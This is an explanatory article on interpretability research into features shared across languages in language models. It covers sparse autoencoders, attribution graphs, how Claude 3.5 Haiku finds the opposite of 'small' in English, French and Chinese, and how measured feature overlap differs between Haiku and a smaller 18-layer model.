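# Features shared across languages inside language models, and how their share changes with model size

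## What a language-agnostic feature is and how one is found

"The house is small", "La maison est petite" and "房子很小" mean the same thing and have no word in common. A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude can read all three. The model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers, which might contain a single representation of a small house shared by all three languages or a separate one for each. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel with some core that serves every language.

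A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that becomes active for a recognisable kind of input or output. It is language-agnostic if it becomes active for the same concept in any language. So far, researchers have found that many features in the middle of a model are common to several languages, while those near the input and output tend to belong to one. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The claim that sharing grows with model size rests on this comparison of two models.

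### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs one more token at a time. A common English word is usually one token, but text in other scripts is often split into smaller pieces. For example, the Arabic letter ث takes up two tokens in the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The three sentences about the house therefore reach the model as three quite different sequences, and anything that unites them has to come from the model's computation.

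That computation runs through a stack of layers. For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Attention layers move information between positions, so the position of "small" can receive information about "house". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately with many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns that sum into an output. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's list into a score for every possible next token. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations.

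A feature for smallness that responds to both "petite" and "小" usually can't be found by looking for a single neuron, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more *nearly* perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model can give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The concepts then interfere with each other slightly, which the model can tolerate as long as only a few of them occur at once.

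This is a particular problem for studying languages. A passage is rarely in both Russian and Korean, so it is convenient for a model to pack both languages into one neuron. Bricken and colleagues offer this explanation for a neuron in their model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Such a neuron need not represent a meaning those languages share, so a count of neurons that respond in several languages could reflect a shortage of neurons rather than shared meaning.

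### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, in order to recover the directions that superposition hides. In the notation of Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, it rewrites an activation as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

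Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers at one token position in one layer, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input. Each feature $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction of length one, and together the features form a large dictionary. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active feature $i$ is on this input, and it is zero for nearly every feature. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, is the error, the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the dictionary does not capture. On the token "petite" we might hope to see a few non-zero terms, such as one for smallness, one for feminine adjectives and one for French text.

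The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes each $f_i$ as a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ and sets negative results to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds the results to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$. Training adjusts both halves to keep the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the features' total activity small. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more entries than $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers could rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few entries. Training uses no labels for languages or concepts. Researchers label the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

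Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

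A dictionary is an incomplete inventory of features, and its contents depend on the text it was trained on. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, argue that a fair comparison of languages needs a dictionary trained on balanced amounts of each, since otherwise the features lean towards the dominant language. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on mostly English text, then checked that it also reconstructed other languages well. That check is reassuring about the total error, but it gives less evidence about whether the dictionary's features are as fine-grained for Turkish as for English.

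### From features to a path through the model

An SAE describes the state of a model at one layer and leaves open how one state leads to the next. To follow the steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Where an SAE rebuilds the same numbers that it reads, a CLT reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLP neurons will add to it, so that it imitates a piece of the computation. Each of its features can also write to later layers as well as its own. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

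$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the activities of the features at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions that those features write into layer $\ell$. A concept that matters over ten layers can then appear as one feature, where ten separate dictionaries might each list it again.

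Replacing the MLP neurons with the CLT gives a replacement model that roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version matched the original's most likely next token on half of a set of test prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they therefore add back what the CLT misses as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns (which position draws on which) from the original model and hold them fixed.

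With those parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, the activity of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target. An attribution graph maps all these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The edges into a feature add up to the input that determines its activity.

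Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the parts of the graph that contribute little to the output. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose 20% of the behaviour explained. Harrasse and colleagues keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the final output score, and the edges that account for 95% of the edge effect. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, and people then group by hand the ones that seem to play the same role, so a published diagram depends a good deal on their judgement. The diagram also doesn't show why attention moved information from one position to another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimated that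 it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

Outsiders cannot run these tools on Claude because its weights are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that makes attribution graphs for open-weights models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

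### What an intervention adds

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions small things is correlated with smallness, but it may have no effect on what the model does. Bricken and colleagues point out that a dictionary trained only on activations could in theory pick up structure in the text that the model doesn't use. An attribution graph goes further, but it is built from a substitute for the model, so it is a hypothesis about the original.

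Researchers test the hypothesis by changing a feature's activity while the original model runs and observing how the output changes. When Bricken and colleagues set a feature for Arabic script to zero, the model became worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. Swapping one feature for another is more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its features for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found with a different prompt, it answered Sacramento. Researchers can use the same method across languages by inserting a feature from an English prompt into a French run and checking whether the French answer changes as expected.

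Interventions often need to push a feature beyond its normal range. Templeton and colleagues, for example, raised one feature to ten times its highest observed value. Such an intervention shows what a feature *can* do, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

### Three kinds of feature

The features for smallness in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are active on "small", "petit" and "小", are the standard example of language-agnostic features. A language-specific feature is active mainly in text of one language and might be labeled "this is French text". Such labels need some care because a feature may track a script that several languages use. The Arabic-script feature, for example, also responds to Farsi and Urdu. It can look language-specific because Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which it is active, but only 0.13% of the training tokens.

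Some features fall between language-agnostic and purely language-specific ones because they come in matched sets, with one feature for each language. Lindsey and colleagues found one feature for an opening quotation mark in French text and another for an opening quotation mark in Chinese text, and the two do the same job at the same point in the computation. Mathematically, such a set is *equivariant*, meaning that the active feature changes in an orderly way when the language changes. A language-agnostic feature is *invariant*, meaning that the same feature stays active across languages.

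Matched sets matter because the common measures of sharing do not detect them. Harrasse and colleagues give each feature a multilingual score. They take a sample of text balanced over five languages, find the fraction $p_l$ of the sequences activating the feature that are in language $l$, and compute the entropy $-\sum_l p_l \log p_l$, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in one language scores 0, one equally active in all five scores 1, and one split evenly between two scores $\log 2 / \log 5$, or about 0.43. The French quotation-mark feature scores close to 0, as does a feature for a quirk of French spelling that has no counterpart in any other language. The French and Chinese quotation-mark features also count as unshared under intersection over union, which is the number of features active in both of two texts divided by the number active in at least one. Two languages can therefore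 have a low sharing score even when the model processes them with closely parallel mechanisms.

### Active, influential, or the same all the way through

When people write that a model "shares" its representations across languages, they may mean that the same features are active in each language, that those features influence the output in each language, or that the whole path from input to output is the same. These claims differ in strength, and people often cite evidence for a weaker one to support a stronger one.

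Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature can be active in several languages without having much influence in all of them. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and labelled certain groups of features in the resulting graphs as multilingual. Of the 27 features in those groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in the pruned graphs for all three. The other ten had too little influence in at least one language to survive the pruning. Some may have narrowly missed the cutoff, so the count of ten is probably slightly low. Still, measuring activity alone would give twice as many shared features as the graphs support.

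A model that answers French questions in French cannot follow exactly the same path for French as for another language. The input and output tokens differ, so at least the first and last steps must differ too. How much of the middle is the same remains an open question. Two languages could activate the same feature for smallness and then reach their answers by different routes, and some of that difference might lie in the attention patterns, which the graphs do not explain.

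### From multilingual neurons to the Golden Gate Bridge

Early studies counted neurons, but they differed in whether they measured activity or influence. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that detect whether information is present in a set of neurons, on 43 languages and 14 morphosyntactic categories (grammatical categories such as number or tense that show in the form of words). They found significant overlap between the neurons that encode a category in different languages. The amount of overlap depended on the category, how close the languages are and the amount of training data. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) measured influence instead and found less sharing. In models that predict the next word, some of the neurons that influence grammatical agreement did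 so in several languages, but most did so in only one. In models that fill in blanked-out words, languages rarely shared any of these neurons. Later work used dictionaries to study features instead of neurons. Bricken and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer model in 2023, and in 2024 Templeton and colleagues found single features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to one concept in many languages.

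The best-known example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In each example, this feature had the highest average activity of any feature. When they set it to ten times its maximum activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is active across languages and that it influences the model's output in English, the language of that demonstration.

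The feature's name may overstate how specific it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature also responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, but they argue in effect that the strongest activations, nearly all of which are about the bridge, matter most for behaviour. That seems a fair defence of the label for strong activations. The defence is weaker if researchers count a feature as shared whenever its activity is above zero, because that count gives weak, doubtful activations the same weight as strong ones.

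## How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in three languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active in many languages, but a single feature can't show how a model gets from a question in French to an answer in French. Lindsey and colleagues traced that path in Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it the same question in three languages:

| Language | Prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | big |
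| Chinese | "小"的反义词是" | 大 |
| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand |

All three prompts stop just after an opening quotation mark, so the model has to answer at once. The answer depends on an operation (taking the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. In shorthand:

$$\text{answer} = \text{word}_{\text{language}}\big(\text{operation}(\text{operand})\big)$$

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese using very similar circuits, meaning similar sets of connected features. Most of the middle of the circuit is the same in all three languages, while a smaller component that tracks the language differs. If Claude contained a separate model for each language, we would expect the three attribution graphs to have little in common.

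### The path from question to answer

In the French prompt, the word "contraire" spans several tokens, so features in the early layers combine them and then activate features for oppositeness that also respond in other languages. At the token "petit", another group of early features detects the word's size aspect.

The remaining steps happen at the final quotation mark, where a group of antonym features becomes active in the middle layers. In ordinary text, these features are active right before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. In this prompt, attention brings over information about smallness from "petit", and the antonym features cause that information to activate features for largeness. Lindsey and colleagues label these "say large" features because they mainly make words for large more likely as the next token. The fuller graph also contains a "predict size" group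 with a weaker effect, which the simplified diagrams leave out.

A parallel pathway determines the language of the answer. In the first few layers, also at the final quotation mark, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document. These belong to the matched sets described earlier, so the Chinese prompt activates their Chinese counterparts. They in turn activate late features that favour a particular word in a particular language. Together with the "say large" features, they produce "grand" after the French prompt and "大" after the Chinese one. The full French graph suggests that the model also uses other words in the prompt to identify the language.

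This account depends on how the researchers labeled and grouped the features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. A diagram built by those rules will look tidier than the computation behind it. Lindsey and colleagues also marked some features so that an extra round of pruning would keep them. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results of any intervention, which made it harder to choose groupings to fit the results.

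### Replacing the operation, the operand and the language

If the circuit separates the three parts, it should be possible to replace one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this for each part.

To change the operation, the researchers used the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "* to find a group of synonym features at the same depth in the model. In each of the three original prompts, they pushed the antonym features below zero and switched on the synonym features. The model then answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features became less active, as expected from the graph. So features taken from an English prompt can change which operation the model performs on a French or Chinese word.

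Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the synonym features are just the antonym features with the sign reversed, which would mean the experiment had removed the same thing twice. They used inner products, which are positive when two directions roughly agree and negative when they oppose each other. Every inner product between the directions that the synonym features read and those that the antonym features read was positive. For the directions they write, the lowest was only slightly negative, so the two groups are not sign-reversed copies of each other, even though they have opposite functions.

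A more serious worry is that the model switched to synonyms only when the synonym features were set to about four times their activity in the synonym prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used six times that activity, a strength they describe as unnatural, so the earlier caution about pushing features beyond their normal range applies here.

However, the crossover at about four times was fairly consistent across the three languages. The English features needed about as much extra force in an English prompt, where they should fit best, so moving features into another language can't explain why the force was needed. In the experiment with Dallas and Austin, the replacements for the Texas features that needed more force were the ones that did not represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit. By the same reasoning, the similar crossover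 in English, French and Chinese suggests that the synonym features fit about equally well in all three.

It is less clear why the natural strength was not enough. Part of the synonym signal may lie outside the inserted features, since even the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Other parts of the prompt, such as the word "contraire", might also keep favouring an antonym after the swap. Either explanation would fit the result, but the crossover at four times the natural strength suggests that the antonym group in the diagram is only part of what makes the model give an opposite.

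To change the operand, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for small size with features for heat at the position of "small", "petit" or "小". They found the heat features by putting "hot" in the English prompt. The model answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. This seems to me the most convincing of the three experiments, because nothing in the French or Chinese prompt mentions temperature. The model has to apply the antonym step to the inserted heat features and then produce a French or Chinese word. The choice of features was somewhat selective. Many other features seem to respond just to the words "small" and "hot", but Lindsey and colleagues used the ones for size and heat because these had the most influence in the graph.

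The researchers replaced the early language-detection features with those for another language, and the model gave an answer with the same meaning in that language. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models and changed the output language by intervening on a few language features in the last layers. It therefore seems possible to change the language either early or late in the computation.

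These results support the separation into operation, operand and language, at least for this question. They provide less evidence about whether the separation is symmetrical across languages, because the replacement synonym and heat features both came from English prompts. Inserting synonym features from a Chinese prompt into the English one would test the opposite direction, which matters if English has a special position in the model.

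In their interventions, Lindsey and colleagues hold the chosen features at their new values up to a certain layer, then let the model run freely. Changes in features before that layer must agree with the direct effects in the graph, so they can't serve as an independent check. Changes after that layer can contradict the graph, because the model may have mechanisms missing from it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the model's actual answers as the most important evidence.

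### Why 20 features were active but only ten were influential

Lindsey and colleagues call the middle of this circuit language-independent partly because its features activate on texts in many languages. Their other reason is that 20 of the 27 multilingual features (74%) are active on all three prompts, though only ten (37%) are influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

Both percentages cover only features that the researchers had already labelled multilingual, so they don't estimate how much of the whole model the languages share. That estimate would require counting all the active features. Even among the labelled features, seven were inactive on at least one of the prompts.

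The gap between 20 and ten comes from how pruning works. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge in the graph, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If the matrix $A$ holds these scaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The term $A$ counts direct connections, $A^2$ counts two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. A feature's score is its influence on the candidate next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Pruning keeps the nodes with the highest scores.

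Influence in this sense is a share of the total, so a feature's influence can fall even if the feature stays just as active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smallness feature supplies half of the input to a "say large" feature in both English and French. If "say large" supplies 40% of the input to the English answer, this path gives the smallness feature an influence of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If it supplies only 20% of the input to the French answer, because features for French words supply more, the influence drops to 0.1. With a cutoff between 0.1 and 0.2, the smallness feature would stay in the English graph and disappear from the French one.

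So the ten features that drop out may still contribute in all three languages, but matter less than whatever else is active. I still think ten is the better figure for how many of these features the model relies on throughout. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence predicts the effect of switching it off better than how strongly it is active. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of an intervention was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

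Comparing two English versions of the question would help to interpret the drop from 20 to ten. If they also shared only half of their active multilingual features after pruning, the drop would reflect the wording of the prompts as much as their language. The counts may also be too low. A dictionary can split what is functionally one feature into several narrow ones, so two prompts may activate different entries that do the same job. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalisation they detect as a lower bound.

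### The attention step between "antonym" and "large"

The graphs leave out the most important step in the computation, which is how the antonym features turn small into large. They do show that the smallness features affect the "say large" features and that antonym features are active.

The missing step seems to lie in attention. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and each head determines which earlier positions to draw information from and transforms that information. Lindsey and colleagues think that the antonym features change where certain heads attend. Their graphs hold where the heads attend fixed, so they drew this connection as a dotted line. They concede that the example could be a kind of "counterexample" showing a weakness of their method.

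Some earlier evidence made their proposal plausible. The forum post *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* describes a search for heads that turn a word into its opposite. Its author took 54 pairs of English opposites and computed which word each head in 13 small open models would favour if it attended to each of the 108 words. Eleven of the models appeared to contain an antonym head. The best head in one of them, Pythia-1b, favoured the right opposite for a little over 60% of the words. The author also disabled heads one at a time in four models. In two of them, the head that had scored best on opposites also mattered most for predicting them. This suggests that heads of the right kind exist, but the test didn't cover French or Chinese.

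Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method for explaining where heads attend. A head computes a score for each pair of positions. One is the query position, which receives information, and the other is the key position, which can supply it. Here they are the final quotation mark and "petit". If $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the activations at these positions, the score is

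$$s = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each activation as a sum of features, and multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\;\mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j + \text{terms with the constant and error parts}$$

A large positive term means that feature $i$ at the quotation mark and feature $j$ at "petit" together make the head attend to "petit". Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

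The researchers found that a limited set of attention heads connects "small" to "large". When they inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to predict "large" in French and began to predict "petit" itself and words close in meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These results fit the idea that the "opposite" features at the quotation mark direct these heads to the adjective, and that the heads then invert its meaning.

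The result supplies much of the missing step, but it explains only the attention scores. How much a head attends to a position depends on how that position's score compares with the others. The experiment also used only the French prompt, so it doesn't show whether the same heads are involved in English and Chinese.

How well the synonym experiment supports the proposed mechanism also depends on whether attention patterns were kept fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their own interventions. If they were fixed, replacing antonym features with synonym features could not change where any head attends, so it would have to suppress "say large" by some other route. If the patterns could change, the replacement would also test the attention step. The change in the model's answer is real either way. The experiment by Kamath and colleagues is more direct evidence because they intervened on the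 inputs to attention.

### English as the default output

The circuit differs somewhat between English and the other two languages. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on the corresponding words in other languages. To produce "grand" or "大", the model relies more on intermediate features that promote a specific word in a specific language.

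The French quotation-mark feature promotes French answers, but its English counterpart has only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. It promotes English answers mostly indirectly, through what Lindsey and colleagues describe as double inhibition. It suppresses other features that would suppress "large" in English and promote its equivalents in other languages.

The strongest negative connection from one English quotation-mark feature illustrates this. It leads to a feature that makes "large" more likely in Romance languages such as French and less likely in other languages, especially English. The effects along a path multiply, so two negative steps make a positive one:

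| Path | Signs | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| English quotation mark → Romance-language feature → English "large" | (−) × (−) | more likely |
| English quotation mark → Romance-language feature → French "grand" | (−) × (+) | less likely |

The English cue works largely by removing what would block an English answer. This is what one would expect if the model answered in English unless something redirected it, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual with English as the default output. They found other similar defaults in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them.

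This finding bears on whether the model "thinks in English". Other researchers have found that intermediate representations lean towards English, some by reading off a model's likely next word before its last layer. Lindsey and colleagues agree that English is privileged but argue that the middle features are genuinely multilingual. These claims are compatible because the privilege they describe lies mainly in how the middle features connect to the output. A feature for largeness can respond equally to "grand" and "大" and still connect more directly to the output "big".

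According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the model translates a concept of largeness into the language of the question. That description fits French and Chinese better than English, where the concept leads more directly to a word. The English default may not hold for language models in general, since it may only reflect how much English this model saw in training. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a more even mixture of languages would have such a default.

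### How much one question can establish

The opposite of "small" is a favourable case for finding shared features, because the adjective is common, the answer is one short word, and all three languages have an equivalent. The meanings are not identical, since French "grand" can also mean "tall", but the prompt doesn't require the model to distinguish the two senses. A question about a legal term or a pun might not have a core meaning that the languages share.

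Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They acknowledge that their selection is biased towards cases where their tools work. For the multilingual case, they also examine translations of three more prompts. In each, the same important features perform the key step in every language, even though the translations share no tokens. This makes it less likely that the antonym circuit is a fluke, but these prompts are also short and simple.

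Extending the approach to harder text would take a lot of work. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Some of what it captures may be an artefact of the tools. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a simpler measurement to find out how widespread multilingual features are. They recorded which features became active on whole paragraphs and their translations, which didn't require tracing graphs or grouping features by hand.

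## Measuring the shared fraction in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

If a paragraph and its translation activate the same features, and two unrelated paragraphs don't, then the model represents the content in a form common to both languages. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They ran each version through the model and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in the text. Then, for each paragraph, each pair of languages and each layer, they computed the intersection over union:

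$$\mathrm{IoU}_\ell(s,t)=\frac{|F_\ell(s)\cap F_\ell(t)|}{|F_\ell(s)\cup F_\ell(t)|}$$

Here $F_\ell(s)$ is the set of features in layer $\ell$ that become active at least once in text $s$. Counting activity anywhere in the text avoids matching individual words, which come in a different order in Chinese and English. However, a feature active on a single token counts as much as one active throughout the text, and the method does not check that a feature responds to corresponding parts of the two texts.

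### A worked example

Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features in some layer, its Chinese translation activates 80, and 30 features are active in both. The union contains 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 features, so the shared fraction is 30/150 = 0.20. A score of 0.20 means more sharing than it might seem to, because those 30 features are 30% of the English features and 37.5% of the Chinese ones.

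Some of the 30 shared features, such as one for the end of a sentence, would probably appear in any two texts, whatever their content. Lindsey and colleagues therefore computed the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Suppose this baseline is 0.08. With lists of 100 and 80 features, that means about 13 features in common, so about 17 of the 30 can be attributed to shared content. The translation's score is 2.5 times the baseline, but only 0.12 higher.

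The score also can't reach 1 when the lists differ in length. If one text activates 100 features and the other 50, they can have at most 50 in common, and the union can't be smaller than 100. The score therefore can't exceed 0.5, even if every feature on the shorter list is also on the longer one. The lists could easily differ in length between languages, for example if a dictionary divides English text into many fine-grained features and Chinese text into a few coarse ones.

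When the score doubles, the proportion of shared features less than doubles. If both texts activate the same number of features and a proportion $p$ of them is common to both, the score is $p/(2-p)$. Raising the proportion from 26% to 46%, an increase of about 1.8 times, therefore doubles the score from about 0.15 to about 0.30.

Another limitation is that the score counts every active feature equally, however much it contributes to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three additional prompts, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. The most important multilingual features made up only 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes in each prompt's graph, but 10% to 58% of the paths ran through them. A model could therefore have a low shared fraction and still rely heavily on the features its languages share.

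### More overlap in the middle, and more in Haiku

The shared fraction is low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues consider this consistent with an existing hypothesis that early layers assemble tokens into concepts and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. Both steps depend on the words and spelling of a particular language, while the processing in the middle layers may not.

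The low score in the last layers means only that few of the features that read their input there are common to both languages. A feature counts only in the layer where it reads, even if the model uses its output much later, so the shared information from the middle layers may still be present.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a higher shared fraction than the smaller model. The difference is largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet. Both models have a higher shared fraction for English–French than for those two pairs.

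Lindsey and colleagues plot these results as curves on an axis marked from 0 to 0.3 but do not state the values. If the highest curve peaks near 0.3, two texts that activate the same number of features would share about 46% of them. So even in the layers where sharing is greatest, more than half of the features active on a paragraph are probably not active on its translation. Some of these features may belong to the matched sets described earlier, which count as unshared.

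### What "more than twice the proportion" refers to

Anthropic claims in its summary that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages, but doesn't give the language pair, layer or baseline. Lindsey and colleagues describe the measurement without giving such a factor, and say only that Haiku "exhibits a higher degree of generalization".

The factor of two most likely comes from the middle of the curves for the two pairs that include Chinese, since the gap for English and French is smaller. If so, it is close to a best case, and the average over language pairs would be lower. It also covers only the features active on these paragraphs, a small part of the millions in the dictionary.

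The ratio between the two models' scores depends on whether the baseline is subtracted. Suppose Haiku scores 0.20 with a baseline of 0.08, and the smaller model scores 0.10. The raw scores differ by a factor of two. If the smaller model's baseline is 0.02, the amounts above baseline are 0.12 and 0.08, so the factor falls to 1.5. If its baseline is 0.06, the factor rises to 3. Lindsey and colleagues plot a separate baseline for each model, so a reader can make this correction by eye from the plot, but not from the sentence in the summary.

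The summary also describes the result as an increase in shared *circuitry*, but the measurement covers only which features are active. Active features may outnumber influential ones, as in the antonym example, so an increase in shared active features need not mean an equal increase in shared mechanisms.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about the smaller model

The smaller model, labeled "18L" in the chart, is the 18-layer test model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop their tracing method. Anthropic trained it only to predict text, without the further finetuning that made Haiku an assistant.

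The smaller model is also less capable. For example, it does much better at adding two-digit numbers if the problem starts with "calc:", whereas Haiku doesn't need the prefix. Ameisen and colleagues also found that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions. However, neither they nor Lindsey and colleagues give the share of French and Chinese in the training text. They also don't give the number of parameters in either model, so we can't tell how much larger Haiku is.

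Ameisen and colleagues give more detail about the dictionaries. These are the largest ones they trained for each model:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens for the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
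| Kind of training text | pretraining only | pretraining and finetuning |
| Penalty on feature activity | the same for every dictionary size | higher for larger dictionaries |

Lindsey and colleagues used the dictionary of 30 million features for Haiku. They don't specify which one they used for 18L in the overlap measurement, but the candidates range from 300,000 to 10 million features, so Haiku's dictionary is probably 3 to 100 times as large.

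### Why longer texts overlap more

The September 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the shared fraction rises with the length of the text. One possible reason is that the model needs some context to determine what a text is about, so longer texts produce a fuller representation that is common to both languages. The rise could also come from noise, because features sometimes become weakly active for no good reason, and others respond to things unrelated to meaning, such as position in the text.

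Noise could produce this trend. If each feature has a probability $p$ of becoming active by accident somewhere in a text, two texts with nothing in common would have an expected overlap of roughly $p/(2-p)$, which is about 0.05 at $p = 0.1$. In texts five times as long, each feature has more chances to become active, so $p$ rises to about 0.4 and the overlap to about 0.25. The longer texts would look much more alike even though their meanings were still unrelated.

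To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers compared only the first sentences of matched English and French paragraphs, then only the last. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so accidental activity should affect both about equally. But if the model builds up a fuller representation as it reads, the last sentences should overlap more, and they did for most paragraphs.

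The researchers then repeated the comparison with unrelated paragraphs and found that first sentences tended to overlap more than last sentences. This also fits a growing representation, because the model would have little information about either text at the start and more to distinguish them by the end. Noise doesn't obviously explain why translations would become more alike while unrelated texts become less alike.

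The second comparison helps rule out features for being late in a paragraph as an explanation, since they would increase the overlap between last sentences whether or not the paragraphs were related. Features for the start of a text are harder to rule out, since they could explain why unrelated first sentences have so much in common. But they would also increase the overlap between matched first sentences, and matched last sentences still overlapped more. The result for matched paragraphs is therefore the stronger of the two.

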